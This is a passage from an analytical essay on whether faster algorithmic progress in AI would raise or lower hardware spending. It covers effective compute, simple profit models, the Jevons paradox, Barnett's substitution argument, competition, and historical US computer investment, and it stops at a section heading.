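# Algorithmic progress and hardware spending in AI: would a capability plateau slow investment or speed it up?

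## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents improve mainly because their developers use more computing hardware and find better methods, which get more out of each unit of hardware. Five large US technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Better methods should affect this spending, but it isn't clear whether they would lower or raise it. A method that halves the hardware needed for a task might halve the spending, or it might make hardware so much more useful that companies buy more of it.

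Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, states the problem briefly in a footnote to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The report forecasts how many large models developers will release up to 2030. If AI capabilities level off at some amount of training compute (the computing work that goes into making a model), and better algorithms act like extra compute, then faster algorithmic progress brings developers to that level sooner and "presumably" slows investment afterwards. If no such level is in sight, faster progress makes the next generation of models more valuable and so might speed investment up. Epoch AI adds that recent history gives the second possibility some support, since algorithms and hardware investment seem to have grown together.

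The words "presumably" and "might" mark the footnote's claims as guesses. Epoch AI wrote the footnote to explain that it had left algorithmic progress out of its forecast because it found little evidence on how such progress affects investment. It noted only that the two outcomes loosely resemble its low and high investment scenarios. Both guesses are conditional, so a reader can accept them without knowing which condition holds.

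Earlier in 2025, Epoch AI had published a longer essay, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheaply trained models led commentators to predict falling demand for chips. The essay's conclusion depends on whether AI is running out of ways to create economic value, while the footnote is about whether capability will level off. Either could happen without the other. Models could keep getting better at things that few people would pay for. Or capability could stop rising while existing models, which need hardware to run on, kept spreading through the economy for years.

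### Compute, algorithms and prices

Compute is the computing work that developers use to make or run AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

Compute has three uses. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Inference compute goes into running finished models to answer users' requests. Final runs take a small part of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6 per cent of it went to final runs. For two smaller Chinese companies,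 Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual FLOP.

Inference has been catching up with research as a use of compute. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. In 2025, the company split its compute roughly equally between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These uses can overlap. When a developer runs a large model to write training material for a small one, the compute can be counted either as inference or as part of the small model's training.

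Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. The standard example is the switch around 2017 to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers the name "software progress", because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Progress is fast, but its exact rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. Ho's best guess is now a factor of about ten a year, with an 80 per cent range from two to fifty.

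Such a gain has two faces. A developer can reach the old capability with less compute, or reach a higher capability with the old amount. Effective compute is a way of keeping track of both:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

If a developer uses 4 times as much hardware as a year ago, for the same length of time, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 12 times. With last year's methods, it would have needed 12 times last year's hardware to get the same model. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute accounted for a factor of 300,000 and efficiency for the remaining factor of 25.

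The same numbers illustrate the footnote's first branch. In this example, capability stops rising at 1,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows fourfold every year until developers reach that ceiling. If algorithms don't improve, developers reach it after about five years, using 1,000 times today's physical compute. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, they reach it in under three years, using only about 47 times today's physical compute. After that, each further gain in efficiency lets them train the same model on less hardware. Without the ceiling, the same algorithmic progress still raises annual growth in effective compute from fourfold to twelvefold, but whether that leads to larger hardware purchases depends on what someone will pay for the extra capability.

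Effective compute is a simplification, and some of what it leaves out is relevant to the question. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that an innovation may cut compute needs by a factor of two for a very small model and a factor of ten for a very large one. A single efficiency number doesn't capture this difference, but developers have more reason to buy hardware when a method's benefit grows with scale than when the saving is uniform. *GATE* also notes that algorithms may improve faster at reproducing existing capabilities than at extending the frontier. The first kind of progress mostly helps followers catch up cheaply. *GATE* still uses the concept, arguing that it is useful enough and that the major AI laboratories plan with it.

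The distinction between physical and effective growth applies to running models as well as training them. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in the capacity to serve AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for the underlying compute capacity. Some of that gap may come from better-suited chips rather than software.

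Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI expected it to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, because chip speed grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year while prices rise slowly. A company with a flat hardware budget can therefore still add compute. The physical compute of a training run is the money invested in hardware multiplied by the hardware's price-performance and the length of the run. Training compute for the largest runs had been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. After allowing for better chips and longer runs, Epoch AI inferred that investment in those runs had roughly tripled each year, so most of the growth in physical compute came from higher spending.

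### Three things that go by the name of plateau

The footnote's first branch depends on a capability plateau, a level of effective compute beyond which further increases add little capability. Two other conditions can also stop spending from growing, and better algorithms affect them differently.

Demand is saturated when users want little more of a product even as it gets cheaper. The longer Epoch AI essay gives the example of mobile phones, where a second phone adds little because a person can use only one at a time. A capability plateau could well cause saturation. If models stalled at the level of chatbots, everyone who wanted a chatbot would eventually have one, and a method that halved the compute per answer would mainly cut the amount of hardware in use. Saturation could also arrive while models were still improving, if few customers needed the improvements. In May 2026 the evidence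 pointed away from saturation. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, in a newsletter summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Developers may also face limits to supply, where they want more compute and have customers for it but can't get the power, chips or money. Better algorithms bring a capability plateau nearer, but they don't bring a supply limit nearer in the same way. They let developers do more with the hardware they can get, which may make each scarce chip worth more. Microsoft gave a small example of a supply limit in October 2026, when it lowered its planned capital expenditure for the year by $5 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) traces the cut to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft wanted less.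 Money is getting tighter too. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that this was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011.

Any of these conditions could cause a compute plateau, meaning that physical compute stops growing. Nobody can tell from flat spending alone which one caused it.

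Saturated benchmarks are weak evidence for all three. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so once models solve nearly all of them, a far more capable model may get the same score. Benchmarks saturate so often that few last long enough to measure a long-run trend, as Ho complains in his guide for Epoch AI. Indices that combine many tests avoid part of the problem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top place in September 2026 with a score of 166, two points ahead of the next model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A full score also has no bearing on how much AI customers want to buy, or on whether a power station will be ready in time. Rising scores don't rule out a plateau either, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally better at real work.

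### What "spending" can mean

The footnote is about investment, which the surrounding report measures narrowly, as the purchase cost of the hardware cluster used for the year's largest training run. Most people who worry about an AI spending boom mean something much larger. Better algorithms can affect these measures differently, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had found better techniques for post-training, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks such as mathematics and coding. With these techniques, they could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, the initial stage of learning from large bodies of data, which had until then used far more compute. The run was also small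 partly because OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had no time to apply the techniques to a larger model. But the new techniques took a lot of experimenting, and OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Whether spending fell or rose as algorithms improved therefore depends on whether it is measured by the final training run or by the research budget.

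A company's total compute includes inference as well as research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's figures on chip users. It owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The same chips can therefore appear as rent in OpenAI's accounts and as capital expenditure in a cloud company's, and adding the two would count them twice. OpenAI's spending also doesn't represent the whole industry's, because Epoch AI estimates that the company used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

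Most headlines use industry capital expenditure, or capex, and the total depends on which companies are counted. Fitzgerald puts planned 2026 spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez gets $828 billion by taking the top of each company's range and including as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

Spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) shows whether AI hardware is taking up a larger part of the economy. Dollar spending can rise while the share falls, if the rest of the economy grows faster. The share is also hard to measure, because the US national accounts have no line for AI. Epoch AI estimates it for data centres from data-centre construction, networking equipment, and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its earlier trend. Broader categories give larger numbers. The San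 Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) reports that information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of all US business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. That figure includes a great deal of ordinary office computing.

The contribution of AI spending to growth differs from the amount spent, because a chip made abroad adds to an American company's spending without adding to American output. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2026. The figure would have been higher without the drag from imported equipment.

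Hardware spending also affects algorithmic progress, because it pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

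## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory doesn't settle whether better algorithms raise hardware spending, but it does show what the answer depends on. In the simplest model, a single developer buys an amount of compute C at a price p per unit. Its algorithms have efficiency A, so its effective compute is AC. If V(AC) is the money it earns from the resulting model, it chooses C to make its profit as large as possible:

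profit = V(AC) − pC

The developer keeps buying until one more unit of compute earns only as much as it costs. That unit adds A units of effective compute, so the developer stops when

A × V′(AC) = p

Here V′ is marginal value, the extra earnings from one more unit of effective compute. Better algorithms affect the left side of this condition in two opposite ways. Each chip adds more effective compute, which makes the chip worth more. But the developer also starts with more effective compute, so another unit probably earns less.

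The net effect depends on how fast marginal value falls. Suppose that it equals k(AC)^(−n), where k is a constant and a higher n means that returns diminish faster. The condition then gives AC = (kA/p)^(1/n). Dividing by A gives the amount of physical compute, and multiplying by p gives spending:

pC = k^(1/n) × (A/p)^(1/n − 1)

At a constant price of compute, spending varies as A^(1/n − 1). The table shows the effect on a developer that spends $1 billion and then finds algorithms three times as efficient.

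| n | How value grows with effective compute | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | As the square root: four times the effective compute doubles the value | $3 billion |
| 1 | As the logarithm: each doubling adds the same amount | $1 billion |
| 2 | Towards an upper limit: each doubling halves the remaining gap | $0.58 billion |
| Hard ceiling, already reached | Not at all | $0.33 billion |

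Returns diminish in every row, yet spending triples in one and falls by two thirds in another, so diminishing returns alone are no reason to expect better algorithms to reduce spending. Spending can fall before developers reach a hard ceiling. Whenever n is above one, total value approaches a limit, and a developer responds to better algorithms by spending less, even though more compute would still improve its model.

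Cheaper chips have the same effect on spending as better algorithms, because the formula for spending depends only on the ratio A/p. Both lower the price of effective compute, p/A. The price elasticity of demand for effective compute is 1/n, so at n = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, and a one per cent fall in price leads the developer to buy two per cent more. The dividing line is at n = 1 because a price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one.

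### From capability to value

The exponent n depends on how capability rises with effective compute and how revenue rises with capability. Suppose capability rises by one point each time effective compute doubles. If every point adds the same revenue, n is 1. If every point multiplies revenue by about 1.4, n is 0.5. If every point adds half as much revenue as the one before, n is 2. Capability rises with compute in the same way in all three cases, so a chart of rising capability can't show which way spending will respond.

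Some people expect earnings to rise very steeply with capability. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) quotes a 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential" and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of effective compute, his claim implies that, at a large enough scale, each extra unit of compute would be worth more than the last. The simple model would then have no optimal level of spending, and the developer would buy as much compute as it could finance. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has a clear interest in the matter and that his claim doesn't seem well defined.

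Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, make a milder assumption in the same direction. In their model, the economic usefulness of an AI model rises more than proportionally when its developer increases compute and data together. They justify this by pointing to the jump in value when models become able to reason or write code. This is plausible for some stretches of progress, but they chose the size of this effect to represent that idea and did not estimate it from what customers pay.

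Hao and Merrill model the developer's choice in more detail. Their firm chooses the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data and the number of tokens to sell. Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, so a better model attracts more demand, by an amount that depends on how these minimums are distributed. Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast a profit-maximising firm's training spending can grow. If customers' willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the limit is a factor of 4.11 a year. They compare this with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute and conclude that developers are scaling up faster than is profitable.

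The 4.11 limit applies to dollars, whereas the fivefold growth is in FLOP, so the two can't be compared directly. Hao and Merrill assume that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, so fivefold growth in FLOP requires spending to grow by a factor of about 3.65, which is within the limit. The limit is loose, however, so staying within it doesn't show that the spending is profitable. Solving their profit formula for the logarithmic case, without the cost of inference (which becomes relatively small as hardware improves), shows that the most profitable level of training spending hardly grows at all. This agrees with the n = 1 row of the table. Growth near the observed rate is justified only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

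Their model also has a case in which training data runs out. The firm gains nothing from making its AI model larger than the data can support, so the amount of compute in the training run is fixed, and cheaper hardware lowers spending. Methods that get more out of each parameter also lower spending, since a smaller model will do. But methods that get more out of each piece of data raise it, because the same data can now support a larger model. Spending can therefore depend on which kind of algorithm improves, as well as how fast.

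### How a ceiling affects timing

Faster algorithmic progress brings developers to a ceiling sooner and with less hardware, but the size of the effect depends on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. For example, if the ceiling is 10,000 times today's effective compute and training hardware grows fourfold a year, the threefold annual efficiency gain that Epoch AI uses in an analysis of training times brings developers to the ceiling after 3.7 years, with about 170 times today's hardware. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's more recent best guess, developers reach it after 2.5 years with about 32 times today's hardware.

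The gap between the two cases widens after the faster case peaks, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the hardware needed to train a model at the ceiling. By the time the slower case peaks at 170 times today's hardware, a developer in the faster case needs only about twice today's.

The example assumes that hardware grows fourfold a year in both cases, but faster algorithms might also change spending before the ceiling is reached. If n is below one during that period, developers would respond by buying hardware faster. If the tenfold rate of algorithmic progress led them to expand hardware sixfold a year, the peak would come after 2.2 years at about 56 times today's hardware, above 32 but still far below 170. The two branches of Epoch AI's footnote could therefore occur one after the other, with better algorithms first speeding up investment and then making much of it unnecessary.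 Several years of rising spending wouldn't rule out a ceiling soon after.

### Spending on inference after a ceiling

A developer at a capability ceiling needs less compute for training, but people can still find new uses for its models as they become cheaper to run. The effect on total hardware spending depends on how much of it went to training and how strongly users respond to lower prices.

A hypothetical developer has a compute budget of 100 units and spends 20 on training and 80 on inference. After capability plateaus, its algorithms become three times as efficient at both, and it passes the whole saving on to users. Training spending falls to about 7. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, usage rises by a factor of 5.2 while the compute per use falls to a third, so inference spending rises to about 139 and total spending rises by about 45 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, inference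 spending falls to about 46 and total spending falls by about 47 per cent.

If the elasticity were exactly one, inference spending would stay the same while training spending fell, and total spending would drop by 13 per cent. Total spending would rise only if the elasticity were above about 1.14, or above about 1.46 if training made up half the budget. A capability ceiling would therefore reduce hardware demand more at companies that spend a larger share of their budget on training.

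Training and inference may also become more efficient at different rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the two efficiencies separately, each with its own research effort, although more capable models help with both. In the example, a method that cut the cost of training to a third but left the cost of inference unchanged would reduce total spending by 13 per cent, however elastic demand was.

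Usage can also rise because people change how they use AI. Zhang and Zhang describe developers who respond to cheaper tokens by building agents that reason for longer, use more memory and call more tools. The elasticity of demand for tokens is the sum of two responses, the growth in the number of finished tasks and the growth in tokens per task. If these were 0.6 and 0.7, neither alone would raise spending, but together they would, because their sum of 1.3 exceeds one. Zhang and Zhang present the rise in spending as a result, but their proof assumes that the response in tokens per task is large enough, which is equivalent to assuming that the total elasticity exceeds one. They give a good reason why demand for AI might be unusually elastic, but whether it is elastic enough to raise spending has to be measured.

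### Coal, fuel and the Jevons paradox

The idea that efficiency can increase the use of a resource goes back to the British economist William Stanley Jevons. *The Coal Question* (1865) describes how this happens in iron-making. When a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises. In Scotland, he reported, coal use per ton of iron fell by more than two thirds and total use then grew tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency can't have been the only cause, since an industrialising country would have wanted more iron anyway.

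Jevons limited this reasoning to industry, where cheaper power opened up uses that had been too expensive before. He thought that households could burn less coal in their grates and that most of what they saved would stay in the ground.

Energy economists now use the term "rebound effect" for any extra use that follows an efficiency gain, and many keep the term "backfire" for cases where total use rises. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, give a simple definition: if a one per cent gain in efficiency raises demand for the service by η per cent, energy use changes by η − 1 per cent. In one of their examples, η is 0.1 for driving, so cars that are 10 per cent more efficient use about 9 per cent less fuel. The formula is the same as the earlier result for compute, with η in place of 1/n.

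A rebound may be small for two reasons. First, demand for a service levels off as people get close to having all they want, so a more efficient heating system leads to little extra heating once a house is above 22°C. Second, efficient equipment often costs more to buy, which offsets part of the saving on fuel. Better AI algorithms also cost money, because they take research and experiments to produce, but the simple model treats them as free.

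Most estimates for household energy fall well short of backfire. Slides from the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy (CCCEP, 2015) give best guesses that rebound cancels 10 to 30 per cent of the expected saving for both car travel and heating. These estimates leave out the long-term transformations that Jevons had in mind. UKERC (2007), an assessment by the UK Energy Research Centre, found some evidence of backfire for certain "pervasive" technologies, and AI may turn out to be more like those than like a car or a boiler. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports that Meta's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because cheaper computing led to new uses. However, Meta is only one company, and it was growing for other reasons too.

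Jevons wrote about tons of coal, whereas the question here is about dollars. If algorithms improve and the price of chips stays the same, physical compute and spending rise or fall together. But chips also get cheaper, so total spending may not rise even when the number of chips does.

### Barnett's argument from substitution

After DeepSeek's models came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox to argue that cheaper AI would increase demand for compute. In his 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not with the analogy. He wrote that economists dispute that the paradox holds in modern energy markets, where most studies find that efficiency reduces total use. He added that even if it did hold there, AI might be different, because no economic law fixes how much use grows in response to greater efficiency. For example, greater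 efficiency has often led to more water use, while better fuel economy mostly saves drivers money.

Barnett instead bases his argument on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between AI and everything else is above one, AI is a gross substitute for other goods, and its share of total spending rises as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, AI is a gross complement and its share falls. Suppose AI accounts for one per cent of an economy's spending and its price falls by two-thirds. In a standard model, its share rises to about 1.7 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5, and falls to about 0.6 per cent if it is 0.5.

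Barnett sees two ways in which better algorithms increase spending on compute. They raise the performance a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute, so larger training runs become more lucrative (the performance effect). They also make AI services cheaper and better, so companies buy more of them in place of other inputs, especially human labour (the substitution effect).

The performance effect raises compute spending only if better algorithms raise the value of *additional* compute, a condition Barnett doesn't state. Getting a better model for the same money doesn't guarantee this. If value rises with the logarithm of effective compute, better algorithms add the same amount of value to small and large training runs, so developers get better models but have no reason to change their budgets. Barnett partly covers this by distinguishing between kinds of algorithmic progress.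 He expects DeepSeek's main innovations to improve performance even at unprecedented scales, whereas distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper.

Barnett's boldest claim, based on the substitution effect, is that if AI could do all the work that people do, companies would be willing to spend at least roughly as much on compute as they now pay in wages. US workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, while all spending on computing hardware comes to about 0.6 per cent, so compute's share of GDP would rise about a hundredfold. He thinks better algorithms would bring this about sooner.

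However, companies may spend much less on AI than they would be willing to pay. If AI could do a job for a tenth of a worker's wage, replacing every worker would cost a tenth of the wage bill. Compute spending would match today's wage bill only if companies bought ten times as much work, or if compute were so scarce that its owners could charge close to the old wage. Both are possible, and the claim again depends on how elastic demand is. Barnett's argument is strongest if cheap AI labour creates uses that nobody would have paid a person for. It is much weaker, as he accepts, if AI stays a useful tool for a limited set of tasks.

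Barnett predicts that both compute spending and its share of GDP will rise. But spending on a gross complement, in his sense, can also rise each year if the economy grows. If AI's share fell from 1 to 0.8 per cent of GDP while the economy grew by 30 per cent, spending on AI would still rise by 4 per cent. Spending on computing as a whole followed a similar pattern after 2000.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

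The simple model has only one developer, but in reality companies with very different budgets can use many of the same methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an efficiency gain, the access effect (more developers can afford a given level of performance) and the performance effect (each developer gets better performance for the same money). Large companies can therefore stay ahead while smaller ones catch up with what the leaders could do a few years earlier.

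The access effect lowers spending per model but increases the number of models that developers train. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers would have had to train more than 200 times as many of these classifiers in 2021 for total spending on them to stay the same. The access effect alone seems unlikely to sustain demand for large clusters, so the case for rising training spending depends mainly on the performance effect.

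A ceiling weakens the performance effect but not the access effect. Some ceilings are technical, as when a model has learned everything it can about a task from its data. Others are practical, as when a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed list of commands and gains nothing from knowing rarer words. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, better algorithms mostly help everyone else catch up. The leaders may keep their customers through habit or by building AI into products people already use, but they have less reason to pay for larger training runs.

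A large developer's lead can also shrink without a ceiling on capabilities. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer that increases its training investment about 3.6 times a year with one that always has $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The large developer pulls ahead at first, but its lead eventually shrinks because additional compute improves its model less and less. The paper measures this lead in loss, a model's average error at predicting text, and a tiny difference in loss could still be worth a lot of money. The result is therefore only weak evidence that large investments will stop paying off.

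### Reasons to wait

Rapid progress also affects *when* a developer should start a training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. An early start gives the run more time, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If the effective computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T achieves effective compute in proportion to

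e^(gS) × (T − S)

Effective compute is largest when the length of the run, T − S, equals 1/g, where g is the rate of progress. With the same budget, a run twice as long would have 26 per cent less effective compute.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.28 for hardware alone, which allows training runs of up to 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress shortened the limit to 1.2 years. With growing budgets as well, the limit was 6.5 months if the developer couldn't add chips during the run and about 10 months if it could. Epoch AI later updated the estimate for hardware and algorithms to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. At Ho's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, the same formula gives about 4.6 months.

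These figures depend on smooth progress and a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues defend the deadline by pointing out that many laboratories start runs at different times, so those that choose a bad run length will fall behind. They expect uncertainty to shorten runs further, because a developer that doesn't know what is coming shouldn't tie up its money for long.

Waiting can delay hardware spending or increase it. A developer has a reason to put off buying chips when they are improving quickly. If only algorithms are improving, it may still buy the chips and use them for experiments until the final training run is worth starting. Halving the length of a run also doubles the number of chips needed to perform the same number of operations. Training times for the largest language models have been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around 2027.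 After that, developers may have to buy or connect more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace. Faster algorithmic progress would bring this point forward, which could raise spending on clusters even though each run starts later.

### Rivals, expectations and existing hardware

In the simple model, a developer's earnings depend only on its own effective compute. If customers choose the best AI model available, its earnings also depend on its rivals' effective compute. In Zhang and Zhang's model of this competition, even a market leader loses value if it stops investing while the rest of the field advances, and it loses value faster when progress is faster. They call this the Red Queen effect. It suggests that better algorithms make developers spend more, although the result gives only the spending a firm would need to keep its position, and the firm might choose to fall behind.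 In the same model, a rival's improvement reduces what a typical firm gains from improving its own product, which is a reason to invest less.

Rivalry can cancel the effect of better algorithms on compute spending. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion and each gets a share in proportion to its effective compute. Each does best by spending $25 billion on compute. If both adopt an algorithm that is three times as efficient, their shares and spending stay the same. If only one has the algorithm, both spend less, about $19 billion each, because the weaker developer gains less from each extra chip and the leader faces less competition. This assumes a market of fixed size. If better models also attract new customers, the earlier reasoning about elasticity applies again.

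Financial trading is one field where competition can reduce the value of more compute. In a simulated market in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), the benefit of upgrading to a stronger AI falls by 44 per cent when stronger AI becomes widespread among competitors, because prices already reflect much of what the upgraded system would find out. Trading is a special case because prices reveal other people's analysis unusually directly. Pilz and colleagues also list trading among the fields where a very small lead can be worth a great deal, so the effect of rivalry on spending is unclear even there.

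Expectations matter because companies buy hardware well before they know what it will earn. A developer that already expects algorithms to become three times as efficient each year has included that in its plans, and only a surprise should change them. Investors will want more chips if they take a surprise breakthrough as a sign that larger models will be more useful, and fewer if they take it as a sign that small models are good enough. This disagreement can't arise in the simple model, which assumes that everyone knows V.

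The model also lets the developer choose its compute from scratch each time algorithms improve. A real company has already paid for its chips, and it will usually keep running them as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. This makes new purchases much more volatile than the total hardware in use. Suppose a company has 100 chips and replaces 20 of them each year. If better algorithms cut the number it wants to 58, as in the n = 2 case, it can stop buying chips for about two years. If they raise the number to 300, as in the n = 0.5 case, it has to buy 220 chips to get there within a year, 11 times its usual order. Suppliers probably couldn't deliver that many so quickly, and if every developer tried to do the same, the price of chips would rise, so the price p can be taken as given for an individual developer but not for the industry as a whole.

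## What happened to spending when earlier technologies became more efficient

Spending on computing, light, cloth and communications rose for a time as efficiency gains made them cheaper. It later levelled off or fell, although efficiency kept improving. Nobody can know in advance whether buyers will respond to cheaper AI in the same way.

### Computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, and calculated the cost of a standard amount of computation on each. His baseline is a person with pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Between 1850, when people did nearly all sums by hand, and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of this fall came after the mid-1940s,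 when the rate of decline rose from a few per cent a year to typically between 25 and 50 per cent.

Barnett writes in his essay for Epoch AI that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Nordhaus's own averages show a smaller fall, with the median machine of 2000 to 2006 computing about 190 billion times more cheaply than the median machine of the 1940s. Both figures are far larger than the efficiency gains in any other industry, and neither includes improvements in software, which Nordhaus didn't try to measure.

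Spending changed much less regularly. The table compares business purchases of computers and peripheral equipment, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series, with US GDP.

| Year | Business spending on computers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $1.2 billion | 0.2% |
| 1984 | $32 billion | 0.8% |
| 1991 | $38 billion | 0.6% |
| 2000 | $103 billion | 1.0% |
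| 2016 | $99 billion | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $179 billion | 0.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | $384 billion | 1.2% |

Business spending on computers barely grew between late 1984 and early 1991, and computing's share of GDP fell. Spending then nearly tripled by 2000, as businesses connected their computers to the internet. After the dot-com crash it dropped by 28 per cent from its peak, and it didn't regain that peak until early 2012. In 2016, businesses spent slightly less on computers than they had in 2000, although the economy had grown by more than 80 per cent in dollar terms.

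Computers kept improving after 2000, so stalled progress doesn't explain the decline. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and slowed only from the mid-2010s, when spending had already been flat for about fifteen years. Costs fell in much the same way in the 1990s and the 2000s, but spending's share of GDP rose in the first decade and shrank in the second, so something about demand must have changed.

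Barnett attributes the stagnation to saturation. Once most offices and households had the computers they needed, a cheaper computer mostly saved them money. The crash is another possible cause, because companies that had bought too much equipment in the late 1990s had little reason to buy more in 2001. That explains two or three bad years well, but businesses would have replaced most of the surplus machines long before 2016. Saturation, or at least a lack of new uses that needed much more hardware, better explains the longer stagnation.

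Barnett's figure for computing hardware, 0.6 per cent of GDP in early 2025, is badly out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, business spending on computers reached an annual rate of $406 billion, more than twice the rate at the end of 2024. Extrapolating GDP from the growth rates in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series gives a share of about 1.2 per cent for the first quarter, above the 2000 peak. The second-quarter share was probably a little higher. The spending figure includes ordinary office computers and excludes data-centre buildings, so it isn't a measure of AI spending, but AI is the obvious reason for the sudden rise.

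Cheaper hardware doesn't explain this rise either. The agency's price index for the same equipment, *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, rose by 5 per cent between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while spending rose by 72 per cent. The index had also been slightly higher in early 2025 than in 2017. Official indices probably miss some of the improvement in AI chips, since Nordhaus found that prices adjusted for measured performance had fallen much faster than the official ones. Even so, spending stagnated in the previous period, when computing was getting cheaper very quickly, then nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2026, when official prices hardly moved. Spending seems to have depended more on what people could do with a computer than on its price. Better AI algorithms may have contributed to the recent rise by making computers more useful, but the national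 accounts can't separate their effect from that of optimism about AI.

### Nordhaus's tests for a growing share

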